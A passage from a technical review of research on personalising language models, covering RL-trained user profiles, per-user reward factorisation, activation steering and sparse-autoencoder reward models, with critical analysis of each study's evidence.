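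| Last ten items and BLUE profile | 30.6% | 51.6% | 26.7% | 37.6% | 43.6% |

A model trained on clothing thus learned something about writing profiles that also helped with books. The result for the whole history was poor partly because the encoder has to compress a long list of product names into one vector.

Text did less well against recommenders trained on the same kind of product they were tested on. BLUE had the best average NDCG, at 0.330 against 0.328 for the next best method. But it ranked the next item in the top ten 52.4% of the time on average, while three methods that learn user vectors from purchase sequences did so 56.4% to 57.9% of the time. Tan and colleagues' claim that BLUE had the best average performance in this setting therefore holds for NDCG but not for the top-ten measure. The top-ten gap was especially large for electronics, where they suspect that success depends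 on details such as brand, model and compatibility.

When profiles were combined with the last ten items, removing the embedding reward alone lowered the share for books from 51.6% to 41.2%, below the 44.2% for untrained profiles. Removing the multiple-choice reward alone left the share at 51.6%. The multiple-choice reward did help when a larger language model used the profile to answer questions, raising its accuracy at picking the next book from 63.3% to 66.9%. Almost all of the improvement in ranking therefore came from the embedding reward, which is based on moving a vector closer to other vectors and doesn't require anyone to read the profile.

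The profiles also preserved what people buy much better than how much they like it. When the larger language model predicted star ratings from BLUE profiles alone, it was off by an average of 1.60 stars for clothing and 1.82 for places. With the whole history, the errors were 1.05 and 0.84. For comparison, always answering 3 can't be off by more than 2 stars. A likely reason is that BLUE treats the next purchase as the right answer whatever rating the user later gives it, so a profile is rewarded equally for predicting purchases the user liked and ones they regretted.

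### Recognising the person from the profile

One of RLPF's published summaries describes a reader who likes historical fiction, mysteries and thrillers, especially well-written ones that are entertaining and thought-provoking. This description would fit many people. In *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization*, Ju, Qiu and colleagues (2026) try to prevent such generic text with BUMP, a method that scores each profile in two directions.

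BUMP holds back a user's final item and shows the profile writer the 15 items before it. In the forward direction, a frozen language model acting as judge reads the profile and ranks the held-back item against eight items from other users. In the backward direction, the judge reads the held-back item and ranks the user's profile against those of eight other users. BUMP scores each ranking as 1/log₂(rank + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third, and adds the two scores.

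A profile that suits everybody may do reasonably well in the forward direction, but the judge has no reason to pick it out in the backward one. One odd detail may make a profile easy to match to its owner without helping much to predict anything else. Removing either direction worsened the results on every measure, and removing the forward one worsened them more. BLUE's comparison of an item with other users' profiles serves the same purpose as the backward direction, and removing it lowered the share for books from 51.6% to 46.4%.

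Ju and colleagues also had to limit the length of the profiles. Without a limit, a profile-writing model learns to add broadly relevant phrases until almost any item seems to fit. BUMP therefore applies a penalty that grows exponentially once the profile exceeds a set length.

BUMP was tested on LaMP, a set of personalisation tasks that includes classification, rating prediction and writing. On a classification task about authorship, a language model was right 53.2% of the time with no information about the user, 65.2% with a profile from an untrained model and 80.9% with a BUMP profile. Profiles by the much larger Gemini 3 Pro gave 78.5%, and those by a version of BUMP's profile writer rewarded for correct answers on the task gave 79.3%. However, BUMP beat this task-rewarded version on only three of the 11 measures across LaMP. BUMP+, which makes the comparisons harder by including profiles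 of users with similar histories, matched or beat the task-rewarded version on nine, mostly by small margins. On the writing tasks, giving the model the user's raw history worked best, probably because a summary loses the person's wording.

"No task labels" applies only to the profile writer. Ju and colleagues still used LaMP's labelled answers to train the model that reads the profiles. RLPF and BLUE don't need human labels for their profile writers either, since both take the right answer from the user's own record. BUMP is more distinctive in using a language model to read the profiles in both directions, so the reward depends on text that another model can interpret.

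### Useful cues and true descriptions

Wu and colleagues argue that a summary needs to be factually consistent to support accurate predictions, but their evidence is mixed. A stronger Gemini model compared pairs of summaries and judged RLPF's more factual than those from an untrained summarizer in 61% to 78% of cases. Wu and colleagues also trained a summarizer directly on a language model's ratings of qualities such as accuracy and coverage. Compared with that summarizer's output, RLPF's summaries were judged more factual in 63% of cases for films, 50% for places and 40% for books. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some invented details remain after training.

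Examples from BLUE show that a useful profile can still contain errors. One user of Google reviews had visited many parks and beaches, along with shops, churches and restaurants around New York. After 800 training steps, the profile correctly mentioned outdoor recreation, but it listed St. Charles Borromeo Church and The Home Depot, a hardware chain, among its evidence for an interest in beaches and parks. An earlier version cited Subway as a sign that the user liked easy access to transport, although the address in the history shows that it was the sandwich shop.

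Tan and colleagues see a trend towards better-grounded profiles in this example, and the later versions contain fewer vague claims about atmosphere. But their reward does little to penalize the remaining errors, because the encoder turns the whole text into a single vector. The name of a church in Brooklyn could bring that vector closer to those of other places in Brooklyn even if the sentence containing it is false.

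In another example, a cyclist had given a Schwinn helmet two stars out of five. After 400 steps, the profile mentioned that helmet in a sentence about products the user favours. The mention may still help to predict another purchase of cycling gear, and the reward does not depend on whether the cyclist liked the helmet.

A cue can also be accurate without being a preference. Tan and colleagues discuss a clothing customer whose next purchase was for a baby. In the figure caption, they credit BLUE with noticing an interest in children's clothing that the other methods missed, but in the main text they credit it with filtering out children's clothing as noise and identifying practical workwear as the customer's real taste. If the caption is right, BLUE found a useful cue, but someone buying clothes for a child might not recognise it as a description of their own taste.

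The best profile also depends on what one wants to predict. When Wu and colleagues rewarded summaries for revealing a user's favourite film genre, performance on that task rose by 25%, but performance at predicting the next film fell by 7%. Each kind of summary may be accurate but omit information needed for the other task. High accuracy on one task therefore doesn't show that a profile fully describes what someone likes.

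The five studies used existing datasets, so the people described never saw their profiles. Wu and colleagues say privacy makes human evaluation of user summaries impractical. Privacy is a good reason not to show someone's history to paid raters, but it doesn't apply to showing people their own profiles.

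## User vectors learned from annotators' choices

### From one reward for everyone to one vector each

Reward models for chatbots learn from comparisons in which someone reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the one they prefer. The standard model fits a single weight vector θ to everyone's picks. If half the annotators like long answers and half like short ones, their choices cancel out and the weight on length ends up near zero, which suits neither group.

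A separate reward model for each person would avoid this but needs too much data. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on one simulated user's answers alone, it took more than 500 comparisons to reach full performance. Researchers therefore borrowed an assumption from recommender systems, that most people's tastes are mixtures of a few shared ones. The reward for answer y to prompt x becomes

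reward = w·φ(x, y)

Here φ returns the scores of a few shared base functions, often about eight, and w holds one person's weights on them. A system would have to put w into words to tell someone what it had inferred about them, which is worth doing only if w contains something specific to that person.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) builds φ from a frozen reward model that turns each prompt and answer into 4,096 numbers, e(x, y). It learns a basis V and sets φ = Vᵀe, so the person's preference vector is again θ = Vw. Training fits V together with the weights w of all the training users. For a new person, *LoRe* keeps V fixed and fits only w, which takes far fewer choices than fitting 4,096 separate weights.

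LoRe's main test with real people used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 participants from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models. With fewer than four training examples per person on average, LoRe predicted 71.0% of held-out choices, compared with 62.5% for a single shared reward. Later work has cast doubt on the 71.0% figure.

### Learning a new user's weights with few questions

Shenfeld and colleagues call their method PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization). They arrange the training data in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers, and record each choice as a 1 or a 0. They get first estimates of the user vectors and the pairs' scores from singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large table by the product of two thin ones. A neural network learns to reproduce those scores from the text, and further training adjusts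 the network and the user vectors together. When the researchers started from random values instead, the results varied much more from run to run.

The method needs several people's judgements of the same pair, which PRISM does not provide. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participants, using their survey answers, and collected about 50 judgements per pair. PReF's results on PRISM are therefore based on simulated choices.

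For a new user, PReF picks the questions whose answers it is least able to predict. Let d be the difference between the base scores of two answers. The uncertainty about that pair is proportional to

√(dᵀH⁻¹d), where H = βI + Σ p(1 − p)·d dᵀ

The sum runs over the questions already asked, p is the predicted probability of the user's choice in each, and β comes from the penalty on large weights. Suppose there are two base functions, β is 0.25, and the only question so far had d = (1, 0) and p = 0.5. Then H has 0.5 and 0.25 on its diagonal. The uncertainty is 1.41 for another pair with d = (1, 0) and 2 for a pair with d = (0, 1). The next question therefore tests the second function. With simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

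The researchers also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF learned each volunteer's weights from the first 15 comparisons. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between GPT-4o's default answer and a revision of it that PReF had selected from a pool of revisions in different styles. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). Some chose it almost every time, and others were close to indifferent.

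This is one of the few tests of such vectors on the people they describe, but it doesn't show that personalizing the vectors helped. Each comparison was between an original answer and a revised one, so if most of the volunteers liked, say, more engaging answers, revisions chosen with a single vector fitted to all of them could also have won. Selecting revisions with another volunteer's weights would have been a simple control. The base functions also came from 84 simulated users, each defined by two traits such as "concise" and "formal", so PReF could not represent tastes unrelated to those traits.

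Each PRISM participant had written instructions for how a chatbot should behave. Adding these to the prompt produced answers that beat non-personalised ones 61.9% of the time. PReF's answers did so 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. Taken at face value, these results show that a few choices personalised answers better than the person's own instructions did. But language models both made the choices and judged the answers, so we can't tell which answers the participants would have preferred.

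### Allowing for uncertainty

LoRe and PReF each predict from a single estimate of w, however many choices it is based on. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon et al., 2026) instead represents each user as a Gaussian distribution. The mean is the user's estimated position in a space of tastes, and the variance is the uncertainty about that position.

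A network maps each of the user's past choices to a Gaussian. The method, VRF, then combines these Gaussians, giving more weight to those with less variance. If one has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0 and variance 4, the combined Gaussian has mean 0.8 and variance 0.8. The base functions have Gaussians in the same space, and the closer a function's Gaussian is to the user's, the larger its weight in w. A new user's weights therefore need no fitting. The calculation takes 0.6 milliseconds once the language model has processed the choices, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that fit the weights.

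VRF also makes less confident predictions when the base functions disagree. Let m be the weighted average of their score differences for a pair of answers and s² the weighted variance. The probability that the user picks the first answer is

σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8))

Suppose a user gives equal weight to two functions. If both score the first answer 1 point higher than the second, m is 1, s² is 0, and the probability is 0.73. If one scores it 3 points higher and the other 1 point lower, m is still 1, but s² is 4 and the probability falls to 0.65. The formula doesn't directly measure how much data the user has provided. A user with all their weight on one function has s² = 0, even if that weight was learned from only three choices.

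On PRISM, VRF predicted 61.8% of held-out choices, compared with 60.1% for a shared reward and 60.0% for Lee and colleagues' own run of LoRe. Its probabilities were also more accurate, differing from actual frequencies by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the shared reward. But the 1.7-point gain in accuracy over the shared reward is small, and changes to training can erase it. Accuracy fell to 58.2% when Lee and colleagues removed either the adjustment for disagreement or a term that keeps the base functions apart. They didn't try predicting people's choices with other people's weights, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from fitting weights to each person.

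Both groups asked language models to name what the methods had learned. For PReF, GPT-4 read the answers at the two ends of each main axis and returned labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". These matched some of the traits the researchers had given their simulated users. For VRF, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read ten choices by people near each base function and returned labels such as "Conversational & Natural". PRISM has no correct labels to compare these with, and Lee and colleagues didn't test whether the labels predict anyone's choices.

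### Giving the reward model a text about the user

A reward model can also take text about the user as input. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps, using 2,830 questions from different people. Each question came with a list of points that the person wanted the answer to cover. For every question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered the points and one that deliberately avoided them. A reward model is correct if it scores the first answer higher.

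Without any information about the user, the best model reached 75.9% in its best subject area. Gemini 3 Flash reached 98% to 99% when it received the true list of points along with the profile. The preferences were therefore easy to apply once they had been put into words, and the difficulty was inferring them.

Adding a profile to the prompt, in this case up to ten of the person's earlier questions, lowered the accuracy of standard reward models. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch with training, since these models had been trained to score answers to a prompt and had not been trained to infer a person's needs from old questions. They then trained a separate model, the planner, to list what the person probably cared about, based on the profile and the new question. Giving the reward model this list instead of the raw profile recovered the lost accuracy and often raised it above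 the level without a profile. Similarly, written summaries often worked better than full purchase records in the experiments on decoding.

Fine-tuning was less successful. Ma and colleagues trained five kinds of reward model at two sizes, with and without a summary of the user, and tested each in three subject areas. The summary raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons for the models with 8 billion parameters, but in only five of 15 for those with 3 billion. The highest average across the three areas, 70.4%, came from a small Bradley–Terry model without the summary, and the best average with a summary was 68.5%. So the summaries mostly helped models that were already less accurate. The comparison is also imperfect because, according to the appendix, two of the five kinds of model received some context about the user even in the version labelled as having no profile.

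The benchmark is a limited test of personal taste. Each person contributed only one question, so it can't show whether their preferences stay the same across questions. The people also never chose between the answers. The rejected answers were good, but human raters scored them somewhat lower for relevance and helpfulness (4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the others). This may partly explain why models given no information about the user did much better than chance.

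### Separating the shared part from the personal part

If a personalised reward model beats an untuned one, the improvement may come from learning what annotators in general prefer. Eldagla and colleagues designed Reward Basis Decomposition to measure the personal part separately. They write each user's weights as

w = w̄ + δ

where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ belongs to one user. The preference vector then also has two parts, a population direction Vw̄ and a personal departure Vδ. Training fits V, w̄ and every δ at once, with separate penalties on the lengths of the two parts. Setting every δ to zero afterwards leaves a single reward for everybody, and the resulting change in held-out accuracy shows what the personal terms contributed.

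Most of the tests used Community Alignment, a collection of choices by 15,000 people in five countries. Eldagla and colleagues selected 200 English-language users who had each made at least 50 comparisons, with a median of 225. They turned the answers into vectors with the same kind of frozen reward model that Bose and colleagues used. That model predicted 64% of held-out choices on its own, and Reward Basis Decomposition raised this to 67%.

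Removing the personal terms changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, where the margin is the spread across repeated fits with different numbers of base functions. On a test set of about 9,000 pairs, 0.0007 is about six choices. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from a better model of what people in general like.

Eldagla and colleagues tried nine penalty strengths on δ, including zero, and found no gain at any of them, which suggests that the result wasn't caused by an overly strong penalty suppressing the personal terms. They also found no gain among the 37 people with at least 250 pairs. In another test, they learned V and w̄ from 140 people and fitted a δ for each of 60 others. Using the population's weights alone for these new people gave 66.6% accuracy. Adding personal terms fitted to five choices lowered it to 65.4%. With 50 choices, accuracy was 66.1%, still no better than with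 the population's weights.

On PRISM, which had a median of only 15 pairs per person, a direction fitted to one participant predicted that participant's choices about as well as a direction fitted to someone else did. The population direction again predicted choices better than the untuned reward model, 63% to 59%.

### Checking the method with planted tastes

Finding no personal tastes could also mean that the method can't detect them. The artificial users described earlier provide a check on this. For them, held-out accuracy was 0.40 higher with a user's own direction than with another user's, averaged over four runs. In the real data, the difference was about zero.

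Eldagla and colleagues then added an artificial preference to PRISM itself. They chose a direction in the embedding space, removed any existing preference along it from the participants' choices, and divided the participants into two groups. They shifted the chosen answers along the direction for one group and the opposite way for the other. Each person still had about 15 pairs. Accuracy rose from 0.54 without the added signal to 0.83 with it. The table compares predictions from one direction fitted to all participants with predictions from each person's own direction.

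| Data | One direction for everybody | Each person's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial users, one run | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| PRISM, no signal added | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, signal added along a random direction | 0.57 | 0.88 |

These checks show that the method works when personal tastes are strong. They are weaker evidence about weak tastes, because the injected taste was half as long as the typical difference between two answers. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a vector's component along a random direction is normally only about 1/64 of its length, so the injected taste was roughly 32 times as strong as the natural variation along such a direction. The only other strength tested was eight times larger still. The checks also used just two groups, with exactly opposite tastes, and real people probably differ in more ways than that. A series of weaker signals would have shown how weak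 a taste the method can detect with 15 pairs.

In a further test with artificial users whose tastes had been planted, about half of the recovered directions were closer to another user's true direction than to the right one. A sentence decoded from such a vector could describe the wrong person, even if the vector predicted most of the right person's choices.

### The dispute over LoRe's accuracy

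These results are hard to reconcile with LoRe's published gain of 8.5 percentage points over a shared reward on PRISM. Eldagla and colleagues' explanation is that the code released with LoRe stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answers reached the reward model with extra brackets and quotation marks. The model could then identify the chosen answer by its formatting. The test data had the same flaw, which inflated held-out accuracy too.

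After Eldagla and colleagues corrected the formatting, the code's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, roughly that of the untuned reward model. They say private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicates that the bug affected the published accuracies. The size of the effect is unclear, because the published figure for PRISM was 71.0%, not 98%.

Lee and colleagues' run of LoRe gives some independent support for doubting its large gain on PRISM. They used a different language model and prepared the PRISM data differently, and LoRe scored 60.0%, no better than their shared reward. But LoRe beat the shared reward by 1.8 points on one of their tests with summaries of Reddit posts, where each annotator had supplied at least 50 training choices. The evidence therefore undermines that gain but doesn't rule out that LoRe can learn individual preferences.

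LoRe also did worse than the untuned reward model in Eldagla and colleagues' main comparison on Community Alignment, which used corrected data. It fitted 99.5% of the training choices but predicted only 61% of the held-out ones, whereas their own method fitted 72.5% and predicted 67%. LoRe had mostly memorised its training data, so a description decoded from its vectors would partly describe chance features of the pairs that people judged.

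### Whether the directions can be named

Vw̄ predicts choices better than the untuned reward model. To find out what it represents, Eldagla and colleagues compared it with directions for eleven concepts, such as confidence and helpfulness. For each concept, they had a language model write pairs of texts that differed in that quality, then averaged the differences between the paired texts' embeddings. Vw̄ was more similar to seven of the concepts than chance would predict, but the similarities were tiny, with cosines of about 0.04 to 0.08 in absolute value.

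The concept directions themselves were much less stable than that. For six concepts, Eldagla and colleagues gave identical instructions to two language models and compared the results:

| Concept | Cosine between the two models' directions |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 0.93 |
| Diversity | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.76 |
| Repetition | −0.25 |

Random error doesn't explain the differences, because directions made from two halves of the same model's texts had cosines of at least 0.85. The two directions for repetition even pointed somewhat opposite ways, although both sets of texts looked correct on inspection. A decoder could therefore output either "annotators like repetition" or "annotators dislike repetition", depending on which model wrote the examples. Eldagla and colleagues recommend naming that model in any such report or averaging over several models.

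The population direction isn't unique either. Directions fitted separately to two halves of 941 Community Alignment users had a cosine similarity of only 0.37. Yet each direction predicted the other half's choices almost as well as those of the half it was fitted to, and the two directions' scores for pairs of answers had a correlation of 0.92. This can happen because the answers in the data vary much more along some of the 4,096 dimensions than along others, so two vectors can differ a lot but still rank most answers similarly. A decoder that names a vector by its angle to concept directions could therefore describe nearly the same preferences in different ways. Describing which answers the vector ranks highly, as GPT-4 did for PReF, seems safer.

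### Why the personal terms may add nothing

Annotators in these data may have few stable tastes of their own. Most people may want much the same from a chatbot, such as a clear and helpful answer, and disagree mainly because they choose carelessly or find the answers equally good. The result for the 37 people with the most data fits this explanation, and so does the success of the population direction with new people. But about a third of the held-out choices in Community Alignment remained unexplained, and they could reflect carelessness or tastes that the method can't represent. If people judged the same pairs twice, one could check whether they agree with themselves more than with each other, without relying on any feature map.

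A shortage of data could plausibly explain the PRISM result, at least for weak tastes. In Community Alignment, each person had about 135 training pairs to determine eight weights, which should be enough. But the base functions also had to be learned, and with eight of them, V contains 32,768 numbers, while there were only about 27,000 training pairs in total. The ways people differ had to be inferred from 200 people. Having more people judge the same answers would help with this more than collecting more pairs per person.

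The remaining explanation, that the features are wrong, is the least tested. The embeddings came from a reward model trained to score quality in general, which may discard much of the information about how people's preferences differ. Neither control can detect this, because both guaranteed that the embeddings contained the relevant preferences. Eldagla and colleagues calculated the artificial users' choices from the embeddings, and they injected the PRISM signal into the embeddings directly. Lee and colleagues retrained their whole language model instead of freezing it, and their small gain on PRISM might mean that better features help, but they changed too many other things to be sure.

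Eldagla and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to what their method can recover with these features and this much data. The conclusion is convincing within those limits, and it implies that a sentence decoded from one of these user vectors would mostly describe the average annotator.

PRISM also contains the participants' own statements, which these vectors ignore. Shenfeld and colleagues reproduce the profile of one participant, who rated the importance of eight qualities from 0 to 100 and gave 100 to six of them, including factuality, safety and helpfulness. Those ratings would hardly distinguish her from anyone else. But in her written instructions she asks for concise, straightforward feedback that doesn't present bad news as good, which is a recognisable preference. Researchers could use the existing data to test whether it predicts the answers she chose, if they used her real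 choices instead of ones simulated by GPT-4o.

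## Named directions inside language models and reward models

Eldagla and colleagues analysed user vectors derived from choices, with any names coming afterwards. Researchers can also start with a name by picking a quality such as luxury, finding a direction in a language model's activations that corresponds to it, and pushing the activations along that direction. Or they can have a language model label features that a network already uses. Both methods name part of a working network, so researchers can change that part and see whether the named quality changes in the output.

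### From example texts to a direction

The usual recipe is the kind of subtraction that gave Mamie and van den Bergh their crime direction. Someone, often a language model, writes texts that show a trait and texts that show its opposite, and the researcher takes the difference between the network's average activations for the two sets at one layer:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

To steer an answer, the system adds a multiple of v to the activations h at that layer:

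h′ = h + αv

A negative strength α pushes towards the opposite trait.

Suppose the activations have only two numbers, one tracking how expensive the recommended places are and the other how formal the prose is. Two texts about luxury give (4, 2) and (6, 4), which average (5, 3). Two about budget options give (1, 1) and (3, 3), which average (2, 2). The steering vector is the difference between these averages, v = (3, 1). If the activations are at (2, 2) partway through an answer, a strength of 0.5 moves them to (3.5, 2.5) and a strength of −1 moves them to (−1, 1).

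The second number also changes, because the luxury texts happened to be more formal. A user who asks for luxury therefore gets some formality too, even though formality isn't part of the vector's name. At −1, the first number falls below its value in any of the budget texts, into a range the later layers may never have processed. Excessive steering tends to degrade a model's text.

Engineers choose the layer and the strength largely by measurement. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) favour layers where the two averages are furthest apart, although the gap also widens because activations often grow larger in later layers. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) looked for a usable strength by testing values from −30 to 30 on five small open models. They compared how strongly the trait showed in the output with the text's perplexity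 (how improbable its words are), and kept to the range where perplexity stayed reasonable.

### A user as a set of slider positions

Bo and colleagues represent a user as a list of strengths on dimensions prepared in advance, such as budget to luxury or touristy to hipster. The system multiplies each dimension's steering vector by the user's strength on that dimension and adds the results. This has the same form as θ = Vw, where the columns of V already have names. But in their main experiments, they steered only one dimension at a time to keep the model stable. They also replaced the subtraction with a closely related step, in which they trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart and used its weights as the direction. GPT-4o wrote the example texts.

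Each answer's luxury score measures how much closer its embedding is to the average of real Yelp reviews of expensive places than to the average of reviews of cheap ones. On 30 questions real users had asked a chatbot, this score rose steadily with the strength in all five models.

Fourteen people rated their own tastes from 1 to 10 and then tried four versions of a chatbot, each on a different task such as buying gifts or planning a holiday. One version let them set the steering strength with a slider from −100 to 100. Another repeatedly asked them to choose between two answers written at different strengths, and moved the strengths towards the preferred answer. For example, if a participant slightly preferred the answer at 50 to the one at −50, the −50 would move to 0. If the next two answers then seemed equally good, the system would settle on 25. A third version inferred the strength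 from the participant's messages, and the fourth used no steering.

| How the chatbot set the strength | Correlation of strength with output | Correlation of self-rated taste with output |
|---|---|---|
| Slider | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Choices between pairs of answers | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Inference from messages | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| No steering | (none) | 0.11 |

The version based on choices matched people's tastes best, but steering can't be the reason, because its steering strengths were unrelated to its output. Bo and colleagues describe one participant whose calibration ended at −75, well towards budget, but who then kept asking for things like designer brands. The output matched the participant's taste because these requests overrode the vector. The slider gives better evidence for steering, since both of its correlations are moderate.

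The reported significance levels look too strong for 14 people. A correlation of 0.46 across 14 independent observations would have a p-value of about 0.1, but the paper reports less than 0.001, so the analysis must have counted several messages from each person separately. The version without steering was also a weak baseline, as Bo and colleagues acknowledge. It did not help people describe their tastes, and the average message was only 59 characters long. Participants rated none of the steered versions significantly higher than the unsteered one for satisfaction, control or likelihood of use.

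A dimension's name may also have a different meaning for the user than it has in the model. One participant liked choosing between answers because it avoided "picking a word that you and the AI are defining differently". Choosing between answers lets the user judge examples instead of translating a taste into a number on the model's scale, as the slider requires.

### Separating the person from the topic

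A direction can also come from someone's own writing. An existing method uses a language model to write a neutral version of each text in a user's history, then averages the differences between the activations for the real and neutral texts to get a "style vector". This method treats every part of the user's writing as equally personal. In *SteerX*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025) try to keep only the parts that reveal something about the person.

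Their test compares two predictions. A language model estimates the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in one of the user's texts, first with the user's other texts in view and then without them:

Δ = log p(token | other texts) − log p(token | no other texts)

If the other texts raise the probability of "gem" from 0.005 to 0.02, Δ is log 4, or 1.39. If they raise the probability of "the" from 0.29 to 0.30, Δ is 0.03. For film reviews, SteerX keeps tokens with a Δ of at least 1. A language model then turns these tokens into a fluent description of the user, which SteerX uses when computing the steering vector.

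A high Δ means that a token is predictable from the rest of the history, but the token may not reflect a preference. If someone mostly reviews films about dogs, "dog" will be predictable whether they love such films or review them for work.

Zhao and colleagues had two models write film reviews and Reddit posts imitating 100 very active users, and scored the results by their overlap with what the users had written. The table gives scores on METEOR, their main measure, which runs from 0 to 1. All the personalised versions also had two of the user's earlier texts in the prompt.

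| Method | Reviews, 8B model | Reviews, 14B model | Posts, 8B model | Posts, 14B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 0.191 | 0.188 | 0.165 | 0.195 |
| Earlier texts in prompt | 0.209 | 0.218 | 0.191 | 0.222 |
| + style vector | 0.210 | 0.220 | 0.190 | 0.215 |
| + style vector with SteerX | 0.214 | 0.219 | 0.194 | 0.215 |
| + output adjustment | 0.217 | 0.218 | 0.209 | 0.224 |
| + output adjustment with SteerX | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.209 | 0.233 |

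Most of the gain came from putting the user's texts in the prompt. Adding a style vector to the activations hardly changed the score, and SteerX changed it by at most 0.004 more. SteerX's larger improvements came from a different technique, which adjusts the model's scores for possible next tokens and leaves the activations unchanged, so they are not evidence about directions inside the network.

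Overlap is also an indirect measure of preference. In the paper's example, the user had titled a review "Don't let the previews fool you, this is a GREAT movie!", and the generated review ends with a warning not to let the previews fool you. If the title was in the prompt, as the example suggests, the model could have copied the phrase without having learned anything about the user's tastes.

### Updating directions from complaints

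Xuan and colleagues study an assistant that offers help without being asked, such as a reminder while someone is cooking. For each user, the assistant keeps a direction and a strength for each of five kinds of preference: timing, priorities, autonomy, communication style and adaptation to context. The user can accept, reject or ignore an offer, rate it from 1 to 5 on each kind, and write a comment.

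The assistant updates its directions when the user rejects or ignores an offer, or gives a rating below 3. It uses its own unwelcome message as the negative example and the user's comment as the positive one. It adds the new activations to two running averages, so the phone doesn't have to store the conversation. The difference between the averages is the steering vector. Repeated complaints increase the steering strength up to a fixed limit, and it decays when no recent feedback supports it.

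This is an unusually direct way to encode a statement, because the user's own sentence supplies one end of the contrast. But "Keep reminders short and ask me first" is an instruction from a user, while the rejected text is an offer from an assistant, so all five directions will also include whatever distinguishes instructions from offers. Having the assistant rewrite its offer to follow the comment, and using the rewritten offer as the positive example, would remove much of this unwanted difference.

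With 1,000 simulated users, the untuned model made the right decision about whether to interrupt 14% of the time. Training on simulated conversations with many users raised this to 82%, and personal steering raised it to about 88%. Updating the model's weights for each user did slightly better, at 90%. As in Eldagla and colleagues' data, most of the improvement came from learning what people in general want. Language models supplied the training conversations and simulated the users, which probably made the task easier. In a separate study, 34 people preferred the personalised assistant's responses more often and reported more trust in it as it adapted.

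### Labelling the features of a reward model

All these methods need somebody to choose the trait or supply the examples. Translating a network's activations into words requires a way to find directions nobody has named yet, such as a sparse autoencoder. This small network learns to convert a vector of activations into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero, and to rebuild the original vector from that list. Each feature has its own direction, and the rebuilt vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Since only a few features are active at once, researchers hope each one responds to a single recognisable theme.

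Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build such a network into a reward model called SARM. They train the autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of Llama 3, taken at the ends of sentences so that the features describe meaning more than individual words. SARM then discards the later layers and computes the reward as

reward = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

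where z holds the feature values and w the learned weights. This is linear utility with z in place of φ and w in place of θ. The version based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active for any answer. As in a standard reward model, everyone shares the same weights.

To label a feature, Zhang and colleagues collect passages that activate it and ask GPT-4o what they have in common. One feature labelled "Ethical considerations" has a positive weight, and one labelled "Derogatory and offensive" has a negative weight. Each label and its weight together form a decoded preference. This reward model gives higher scores to text that involves ethical considerations and lower scores to offensive text.

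Some of the published passages fit these labels poorly. The examples for "Ethical considerations" include an invitation to ask any further questions, which is a polite way to end an answer. The positive weight might therefore reward polite endings as much as ethics. The examples for "Derogatory and offensive" include advice to live frugally, move often and use aliases, which may be suspicious but isn't offensive. A better check would be to give the label to someone who hasn't seen the passages and ask them to predict which new passages activate the feature.

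Zhang and colleagues also took the feature whose activity best separated preferred from rejected answers to safety questions and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for good answers to a new set of safety questions rose, while other scores barely changed. The rise follows from the formula for any answer in which the feature is active, so the informative result is that the feature was seldom active elsewhere. The test shows that the feature is selective, but not that its label describes what a chatbot would learn from it, because they chose the feature for its activity rather than its label and did not train a chatbot on the altered reward.

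Readable features did not make the reward model less accurate. The larger SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1. When the autoencoder started from random values instead of trained ones, the score fell to 68.4.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, apply sparse autoencoders to the preference data instead of to a reward model's layers. They describe the features that distinguish the two answers in each pair, then estimate how well each feature predicts people's choices. Reddit users favoured jokes and informality, while annotators in some other datasets disliked them. They also gave individual annotators in the Community Alignment dataset their own weights on the more subjective features, and report better predictions. Eldagla and colleagues found no such gain on the same dataset. Since the two groups used different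 features, the disagreement makes it more plausible that unsuitable features explain part of Eldagla and colleagues' null result.

### Choosing the names before the weights

A designer can avoid labelling features afterwards by scoring answers on named qualities from the start. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) takes these qualities from the constitution Anthropic published for Claude, a long document about how the model should behave. Claude Opus 4.7 turned the constitution into 329 items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and the researchers revised the list over several rounds. A language model scores each answer on the items, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The experiments used 89 items.

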